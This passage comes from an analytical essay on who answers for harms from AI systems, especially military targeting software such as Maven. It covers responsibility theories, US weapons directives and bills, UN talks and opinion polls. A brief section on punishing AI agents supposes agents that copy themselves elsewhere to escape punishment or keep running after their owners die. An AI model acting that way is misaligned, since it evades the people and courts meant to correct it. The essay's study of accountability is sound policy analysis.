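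Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive argument. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, think people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment, so on their view the driver is not answerable. They could say the driver should show sympathy without owing anyone an account. But the parents seem entitled to more from the driver than from a passerby who saw the accident.

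If Kiener is right, AI harms tend to leave too many answerable people, not too few. Engineers, testers, regulators and users all contribute to a self-driving vehicle's crash, and many of them have a duty to prevent one. In the Minab case, Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for the underlying data would not settle whether it has to answer. That would depend on whether it contributed to the deaths and had a duty to guard against errors of this kind, for example by warning users about old records.

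Trystan Goetze has proposed a similar idea called "moral entanglement," in which people can take responsibility for harm caused by a system they are closely connected with, even if they are not to blame for it.

These replies preserve much of the case for human accountability. Relatives can get an explanation from a person who did nothing wrong, but those who want someone to blame may not find anyone, and punishing a blameless officer to satisfy them would be unjust.

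### The impossibility theorem

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, presented a theorem that seems to turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical fact. They considered groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, which they call human-agent collectives. For each type of outcome, every member *i* of the group receives a share of responsibility ρᵢ, and the shares must satisfy four axioms:

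- Attributability: members get a share only if their actions affected the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which an AI agent influences a human and the human's response influences the agent. It defines an agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop.

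Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that none of the members can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each would have to predict an agent that is partly unpredictable. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no allocation satisfies the axioms when:

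**Λ > 1 − 1/*n***

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In the paper's example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9, and 10% of the responsibility is assigned to nobody. Audits would not change this unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

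Many real systems do not meet the theorem's conditions. If software recommends a target, an officer approves it and a crew launches a missile, there is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the software is. Public accounts of Minab suggest a process like this. A system that adjusted its recommendations in response to officers during the same decision might meet the conditions, but Tibebu and Shemtaga have not measured Λ for any deployed system. They tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which, as they acknowledge, shows only that the model is internally consistent.

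The axioms are a more serious problem, because they can conflict even without AI. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, and fires at another person, who dies. The chance of death was one in six, so the shooter's share of responsibility can be at most 1/6, but nobody else affected the outcome, so it must also be 1. By these axioms, nobody can properly hold the shooter responsible. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that a satisfactory allocation always exists when there is no loop.

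The proof also has a gap. An inequality in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the main result leaves it out. If an outcome has a 90% chance of happening whatever the agents do, everyone can foresee it, even if the agents are hard to predict.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that "responsibility is not a pie." The company that supplies an AI system and the person who deploys it can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so one's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Courts already do something like this when they hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm they caused together.

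The theorem therefore supports a modest warning about naming one overseer for a highly autonomous system, but does not show that human accountability is impossible. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that naming one overseer would make the allocation complete on paper, but would violate attributability if that person had no effect on the outcome.

### Holding the AI system or its owner accountable

Another objection is that the law could hold AI systems accountable directly. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as needed. An AI system could then face sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner does not appear. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's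 money or "arrest" its software. This would be most useful for an agent that pays for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) doubts that punishing AI agents is feasible. If a court punishes one instance of a model, the user can open a new chat and do the same thing again. If the court punishes the whole model, it also punishes instances that did nothing wrong. An agent that can copy itself elsewhere may escape punishment.

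Seizing an agent's money avoids some of these difficulties because it is meant to compensate victims, which doesn't require anything to suffer. It could also give the people who profit from an agent a reason to be careful. But money is an especially poor remedy for irreversible losses, and victims' relatives would still have nobody to explain why the agent had been running. A military system like Maven has a supplier and a user, so there is no missing owner for the agent to replace.

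Holding companies liable is more practical. Unlike an AI system, a company has assets and cannot escape a fine by opening a new chat. If incentives were all that mattered, a large enough fine might make it unnecessary to identify any individual. But company liability often depends on what particular people did. Krook notes that UK criminal law attributes a state of mind to a company only through a senior person who represents its "controlling mind and will." Victims also do not learn from a fine who made the decision, and shareholders may pay for a choice they knew nothing about. Company liability is therefore a useful addition to human accountability, but it can replace it only if one accepts the incentive argument and rejects the other three.

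### When the AI is more accurate

The most practical objection is that requiring humans to decide will lead to more deaths wherever AI makes fewer mistakes. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that provides some evidence for this. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians who could use reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

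In 100 of the very hard cases, the system would make 17 errors and the physicians would make 64. The cases were simulated, and a wrong diagnosis does not always cause irreversible harm, because a doctor may notice that the treatment is not working. But if the results were even roughly similar with real patients, a rule requiring physicians to diagnose without the system would be very hard to defend.

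The strong version does not require that, since a physician could see the system's diagnosis before deciding. Whether this helps depends on which diagnoses the physician changes. Suppose the physician corrects half of the 17 errors the system makes in every 100 cases, a gain of 8.5 cases. If the physician also overrules more than about one in ten of the 83 correct diagnoses, patients as a group are worse off than if the system had decided alone. The figures above compare the system with physicians working without it, so they do not show whether physicians who see its diagnoses are more likely to improve the results or worsen them.

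Sometimes no qualified person is available. Matthias described software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the software's purpose, because a place with such an expert would not need it.

However, a human can answer for adopting a system without making each of its decisions. Baum and colleagues describe in detail how this could work. Before an AI agent starts, the person in charge specifies its purpose, what it may do, what it should take into account, and when it must refer a matter to a human. Afterward, that person examines what the agent did and revises the instructions. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the leader has to explain whether the instructions protected confidential work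 and whether anyone was checking the results often enough, but not why the agent chose that address.

A hospital director could answer for a diagnostic system in the same way. Matthias rejected reliability statistics as an answer to the question of responsibility because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. They are much more relevant to whether the director should have adopted the system. A director could tell a patient's family how often the system and the available physicians were wrong, which cases went to a physician, and what the hospital did about earlier errors. The family would learn why the hospital trusted the system, though perhaps not why the system failed in their case.

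This reply works only if the director can find out what the system is doing and change it. Baum and colleagues accept that current technology may not allow this for some high-risk agents, and say that organizations should then wait to deploy them. Records and instructions that nobody uses can also create an illusion of control.

Except in decisions to kill, the accuracy objection is therefore a serious problem for the strong version of the principle but hardly affects the weak and middle versions. The incentive argument even supports holding whoever chose the system accountable, since that choice may affect more patients than any single diagnosis.

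Killing is different because the dignity argument does not depend on accuracy. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human crews did, someone who insisted on a human decision for every strike would have to accept the extra deaths for the sake of respect. That would be hard to defend to the relatives of the dead. The Microsoft study tested diagnosis in simulated cases, where the system could ask questions and order tests before it answered, so it does not show that such a weapon exists. At Minab the information was wrong, and a more accurate system working from the same record could still have recommended striking the school.

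## Human judgment over lethal force: what the rules require

No US rule requires a person to approve each lethal shot. Pentagon policy and the bills before Congress mostly follow the middle version of the principle, in which people set a weapon's limits in advance and can intervene. They differ on whom the military must identify as responsible, which weapons are exempt, and whether the rules cover software like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them.

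### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets a person has already selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

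Most of the directive concerns what happens before anyone uses the weapon. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. Whoever authorizes or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

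Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review for an urgent military need, but not the legal part. Four kinds of weapon do not need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers
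- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon selects objects as its targets, not people.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive does not ban any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article about the 2012 version from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

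In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of judgment varies between weapons and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. On this view, human judgment does not mean manual control. It means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) gives an example. A commander authorizes a system to attack enemy armored vehicles for one hour inside fixed boundaries, and sets how confident it must be before firing and when it must abort. Nobody approves the individual shots, but a person has decided what the system may attack, where and for how long. (One of the article's two authors runs a defense company, which might benefit from permissive rules.)

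A flexible standard makes sense because no single level of judgment would suit both a missile interceptor and a drone that searches for individuals in a city. But the flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has violated the standard. An officer who has to explain a strike can argue that the level of judgment was appropriate, and an investigator has no definition to check that claim against.

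The flexible wording also lets the Pentagon change its practice without changing the directive. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, reported that the doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" but envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive would not stop the Pentagon from abandoning that practice.

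The Pentagon may already have issued a new version of the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by about September 3, and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as still pending on July 24. There has been no public sign of its release since, so any changes are unknown.

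### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually prefer the standard of "meaningful human control." The British organization Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it spread through the UN talks without an agreed definition. The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 article by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a machine:

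- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy trucks because they carry ammunition. A system that also destroys a truck marked as an ambulance does not track the commander's reasons, even if it hits everything it aims at. If nobody involved knew that the system ignores such markings, it also fails the tracing condition.

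Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and approval does not guarantee that a system meets them. An operator who clicks "approve" without seeing the relevant facts does not help the system meet the tracking condition. If that operator also does not understand how the system picks its targets, they may not help it meet the tracing condition either.

The directive requires a design that leaves room for human judgment and procedures to check that design. Meaningful human control depends more on results, because the system's behavior has to fit people's reasons when they use it. The tracing condition also addresses the responsibility gap before a system is used. If nobody understands the system well enough to be responsible for it, it is not under meaningful human control, and an army that accepts the standard should not use it.

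The standard is harder to enforce than the directive's procedures, because an inspector can more easily confirm that three officials signed a review than that a weapon responds to the right reasons. A designer, a commander and an operator may also have different reasons, so a rule would have to specify whose count.

### A ship under missile attack

Suppose a ship's captain sets a gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The gun's radar picks out fast objects heading for the ship, and the gun fires at them while an operator watches and can stop it.

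Under the directive, the gun is an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets once the crew has activated it. It is exempt from senior review because it is supervised and defends a crewed ship against fast incoming objects, but it must still meet the requirements for design and testing. The human judgment lies in the captain's decision to turn on the automatic mode and in earlier decisions about what speed and course make an object a threat. The gun can therefore meet the standard without anyone approving individual shots. The exemption would not apply if the navy wanted the gun to select people as targets.

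Whether the gun meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on what else is in the sky. It meets the tracking condition if it fires at missiles but not at airliners or friendly aircraft. It meets the tracing condition if the captain understands how the gun distinguishes them and when it is likely to fail. It would probably meet both conditions in the open sea with only missiles approaching, but it might not near a busy airport.

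During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries twice fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. Small Wars Journal cites a Defense Science Board review that found a chain of failures involving aircraft identification, operating protocols, displays, software and the operators' trust in the system. A similar battery today could qualify for the directive's exemption for defensive weapons. But in both incidents the Patriots did not meet the tracking condition, because they did not respond to the fact that the aircraft were friendly. The directive's testing requirements are meant to catch such problems, but testers can miss situations they did not think of.

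The Minab strike is the reverse case, because it could satisfy the directive and still fail the tracking condition. Officials say that people reviewed the targets, and the Tomahawks apparently flew where people had sent them, so the directive would treat the missiles as semi-autonomous at most. But no person or automated step in the process responded to the fact that the building was a school.

### The Senate committee's text

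In June 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defense policy bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and add a new requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force."

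The text is more specific than the directive about what this involves. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would make accountability much more practical, because an officer can hardly explain a decision that nobody can reconstruct. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

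According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill puts the existing review process into law. Putting it into law matters even where the wording stays the same, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as the president has just ordered it to do, but only Congress can change a statute.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the text would also prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." Despite the headline, the ban's strictness depends on what "appropriate" means. The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. Its text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and the bill provides for a military command devoted to robotic and autonomous systems.

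Testing may be the weakest part. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that each system works as expected against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

The text had support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority included it in the draft. The committee approved the whole $1.1 trillion defense bill by 18 votes to 9. All nine opponents were Democrats, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) lists among them Mark Kelly, Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin, who had each proposed their own rules for military AI. Because they were voting on the whole bill, their votes are weak evidence of what they thought of its AI provisions.

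### The rival bills

Three other proposals would go further in some respects. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which went into the committee's text. In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, all Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House.

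| | Beyer and colleagues (House) | Schiff (Senate) | Kelly (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the military must identify | Each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force | The highest-ranking officer with command over the weapon | Nobody in particular |
| Human role in an attack | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop if the purpose is lethal | The commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | People can supervise and intervene "when appropriate given system design" |
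| Records | One report to Congress on how the rules are working | Targeting data, system logic, operators' actions and the accountable commander, plus a record of incidents | Targeting data, system logic and operators' actions, plus a record of incidents |
| Weapons that intercept incoming attacks | Exempt from all of the bill's requirements | Supervised systems exempt from advance review, except near dense populations or essential civilian infrastructure | Allowed if human supervision is part of the design |

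The House bill is less strict than some descriptions of it. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that the bill would ensure humans make the final decision to use lethal force. The bill's text allows "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," so a commander who watches a weapon and can stop it would apparently be enough to meet the requirement.

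Its most distinctive requirement, which applies for five years, is that a commander or operator verify the target whenever the military uses force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system. They must use a secondary source or data that was not generated solely by AI. This might not have prevented the Minab strike. An officer could have checked Maven's recommendation against the same outdated record, which came from human analysts, and arguably complied. Requiring recent evidence that does not depend on the original record would be more likely to catch such errors.

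The missile defense exemption also seems too broad. It makes sense to excuse a ship's crew from verifying each incoming missile with a second source, but the exemption also covers all the bill's other requirements, including the duty to identify who is responsible, which the military can do before an attack. Small Wars Journal argues instead that by exempting these systems, the sponsors have conceded that some autonomous engagements are acceptable and should now consider which others are.

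Schiff's bill comes closest to making someone accountable for every attack. It requires an officer to be accountable under military and international law for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. If the bill had covered the Minab strike, that officer would probably have been Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, and Congress and the victims' relatives would know whom to question. But no commander could personally judge 1,000 targets in a day, so the commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" would in practice mean setting limits for whole classes of strikes.

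The directive forbids a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from picking new targets when it loses contact with its operator. Schiff's bill would also extend this rule to autonomous weapons, so an autonomous drone that lost its link could attack only what a person had already selected. That would prevent some mistakes, but armies want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the link.

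Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand a weapon's operating context, to supervise and stop it, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This definition covers control but not accountability, since a commander who could have stopped a weapon but didn't might never have to explain why. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" also weakens the requirement, because a manufacturer could build a weapon that nobody can supervise and then argue that its design made supervision inappropriate. However, if a weapon could choose and attack targets without supervision, the director of operational testing would have to certify that it "allows for ultimate human responsibility" before the military could field it.

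The bill has useful provisions that the others lack. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, and they would have to keep practicing identifying targets by hand. The record of incidents would include cases in which an AI system selected the wrong target but nobody fired, so the Pentagon could learn from errors that people caught.

None of this was law as of November 17, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its own defense bill 216 to 212 in July. The Senate had failed to open debate on the committee's version, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, the bills will expire, along with the three separate proposals, and there is no sign of a vote on any of those three. The committee's AI provisions could easily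 return in that case, since Reed is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' midterm victory.

### Nuclear weapons

The rules on nuclear weapons come closest to the strong version of the principle. The Senate committee's text would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

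The two formulas differ in the word "informing." In 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched several missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. His job was to assess the warning, not to order a launch. If software had done that job, a rule like the committee's would not have applied, even though a leader would then have had to decide within minutes based on a false report.

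Schiff's bill is closer to the 2022 policy, because it would forbid removing a human from the chain of decisions that inform or carry out a president's orders. A separate Gillibrand bill would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. An unsuccessful 2023 bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have addressed both issues by denying funds to autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons or select targets for them without meaningful human control, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

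Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had not said this jointly before. The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification, and does not cover early warning or targeting.

Agreement is probably easier here because the main objections to human approval are weak. Launch decisions are rare enough for a person to consider each one. Both countries also keep nuclear weapons on submarines that could survive a first strike, which reduces the pressure to respond within minutes.

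### The UN talks

The treaty talks on other weapons have moved slowly. They take place under a UN convention that works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit what they can target and where and how long they can operate, and require that people be able to supervise them. The Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

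A draft that negotiators discussed in 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The phrase combines "judgement," the American term, with "control," the term its critics prefer, but "context-appropriate" leaves the phrase as flexible as the Pentagon's directive.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so it is a better guide to what most governments want. In December 2024 it approved further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A similar resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, but the United States, which had voted in favor in 2024, voted against it. These votes show broad support for talks but don't show agreement on what a treaty should forbid, and the opponents included two of the largest military powers. The negotiating group was due to report to a review conference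 of the convention in November 2026.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Most of these rules apply to weapons, and it is disputed whether software that selects targets counts as a weapon. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it seems not to cover Maven, which does not fire anything.

CSIS argues that the current definition is out of date because the important choices may now happen before anyone launches a weapon. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no autonomy of its own if software has chosen the coordinates. An army could therefore hand over most of the decision to software without fielding an autonomous weapon, as the term is now defined. CSIS proposes treating the "AI-enabled kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

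The usual military definition of a weapon system gives this some support, because it includes all the equipment a weapon needs to work. But satellites, maps and weather forecasts also help a missile reach its target, and few people would call them weapons. Planning software also has uses unrelated to attacks. Just Security is more cautious than CSIS. It finds that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms, but it would tighten the directive's definitions rather than replace them.

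If Maven were classed as a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets from its recommendations, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The main change would be that Maven had to meet the directive's requirements for testing and for controls that operators understand. Those requirements could still have helped at Minab, because a realistic test with old records might have shown Central Command that it could not rely on Maven to flag outdated ones.

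Whether a bill covers such software could also depend on small differences in wording. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires that it can "select and engage" targets, while Schiff's bill covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or," software that only selects targets would qualify under the bill, provided it counts as a weapon system.

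Congress could avoid the question of whether targeting software is legally a weapon by regulating the use of force instead. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The House bill by Beyer and colleagues applies to any use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system, which would include a strike planned with Maven. This seems the better approach, because a wrongly listed building is in the same danger whether or not the software that recommended it counts as a weapon. But the bill does not define "AI-enabled system," and the phrase could cover a missile whose only AI is in its navigation. A definition limited to software that proposes, ranks or selects targets would cover Maven without covering every weapon that contains some AI.

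## How widely the principle is accepted

In surveys, large majorities of Americans in both parties say that a human should make the final decision to kill. Fewer people object to AI control when they are asked about a particular autonomous weapon, told that rival countries are developing such weapons, or told that fewer people would die. The surveys cover only part of the principle, because they measure opinions about who should make a decision, not who should answer for it.

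### American polls on the decision to kill

The highest figure comes from a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on March 20–23, 2026, about three weeks after the Minab strike. For military strikes that could kill people, 93% said that a human must make the final decision, and 7% said that AI systems alone should have the final say. At least nine in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted a human to decide, as did 90% of voters who had served in the military.

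The same voters disagreed about autonomous weapons. About four in ten were comfortable with the military using them. Republicans were more likely to be comfortable than Democrats (52% to 27%), men more than women (43% to 31%), and Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement more than other Republicans (58% to 40%).

These answers seem hard to combine, since an autonomous weapon can attack without waiting for anyone's approval. But if at least 90% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision and 52% were comfortable with autonomous weapons, at least 42% gave both answers. Some may think that the officer who launches the weapon has made the final decision, which is close to the middle version of the principle. Others may not have been clear about what an autonomous weapon is.

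Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found lower but still substantial support. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults on March 6–8 for the group, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, while 11% disagreed and 14% were not sure. 73% said military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target.

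Much of the gap between 73% and 93% probably comes from the answer options. Morning Consult let people say they were not sure, and about 15% did, whereas the Fox results show nobody undecided. Among Morning Consult respondents who gave an opinion, about 85% wanted operator approval. The polls also sampled different groups, with one covering registered voters and the other all adults. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, found that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

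One result in the Morning Consult poll seems to contradict the others. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to choose for themselves when to kill in war, with no human making the final decision, 29% of respondents agreed and 57% disagreed.

The wording makes this result hard to interpret. The item is a yes-or-no question, but the answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." The question ends by mentioning a human making the final decision, so someone who read it quickly might have answered "strongly agree" to support the human making it. The word "ever" also makes people think of exceptions. Someone who wants an operator to approve nearly every attack could still agree because a ship may need to shoot down a missile before anyone can react.

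After weighting, 632 of the poll's respondents (29%) agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone, but only 276 opposed a policy of operator approval. At least 356 people, or about one in six, therefore agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone without opposing operator approval. The 29% figure probably overstates how many Americans reject human approval, although the poll can't show by how much.

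*New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), which announced the results for Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave the 75% figure but left out the 29%. The group's president concluded that the public "overwhelmingly supports" mandatory human oversight of autonomous weapons. The questions about operator approval support that conclusion better than the 75% figure does, because a person can want human judgment to play some part in war without wanting anyone to approve each attack.

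### Nine countries

Surveys outside the United States show the same preference for human control, but also more acceptance of autonomous weapons than the American polls might suggest. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers online between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

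That last use had the lowest average rating in every country. But the averages were not very low:

| Country | Autonomous system that destroys enemy units | AI that identifies targets for future air strikes | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 |
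| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 |

(The last column shows agreement with a statement, also from 1 to 7.)

Jungherr and colleagues write that only Britain's average for the autonomous system, 3.89, fell below the midpoint. They give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4. Their statement is correct only with the midpoint of 4.

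An average near 4 can also hide strong disagreement. The American ratings of the autonomous system had a standard deviation of 1.97, which is large on a seven-point scale, so many Americans must have rated it very high or very low. Taiwanese ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

The averages probably overstate acceptance somewhat, because many people rated none of the six uses, and those people tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy. In France, 28.5% of respondents answered "cannot assess" for all six, compared with 6.6% in China. The researchers advise treating comparisons between countries as approximate, partly because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

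The largest contrast is between the first and last columns of the table. Americans agreed strongly, at 6.05 on average, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. Yet they rated a system that does much the same thing at 4.31, slightly on the "appropriate" side. The wording may explain part of the difference. "Life and death" brings a victim to mind, while "enemy units" could be tanks or drones, and a "defense system" sounds like a response to an attack. Some respondents may also have assumed that a commander would control the system by deciding when to turn it on. People also tend to agree with general statements in surveys, especially ones that sound obviously right.

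Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was also less strongly related to ratings of the autonomous system than general views of AI were. With other attitudes held constant, people whose moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the system 0.17 points lower, while people whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses, moral opposition was almost unrelated to the ratings. The study can't show what caused these differences, but many people seem to judge a weapon partly by whether they like AI in general.

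The second column of numbers is the most relevant to Minab, because Maven recommends targets. In every country, the average respondent considered it appropriate to use AI to identify targets for air strikes. Ipsos finished collecting answers two days after the strike on the school, so these ratings mostly reflect opinion before the public could have learned what Maven's role was.

### What the questions test

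The figures differ so widely partly because the questions test different versions of the principle.

| Question | Result | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
| Must a human make the final decision on a strike that could kill? (Fox News) | 93% yes | Strong |
| Should an operator have to approve lethal force before an AI system kills? (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 73% yes | Strong |
| Should decisions about lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 75% agree | Middle |
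| Is an autonomous defense system that destroys enemy units appropriate? (Jungherr and colleagues) | US average 4.31 out of 7 | Exceptions to the strong version |

Even the Fox question does not purely test the strong version. A general who approves a strike on 1,000 targets at once has made the final decision without considering each target. The poll does not show how many of the 93% would be satisfied with that.

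The questions with the highest support also don't mention any downside to having a human decide, such as a lost ship or more civilian deaths. When pollsters do mention a downside, opinion can shift considerably. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall described a Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favor and 32% against.

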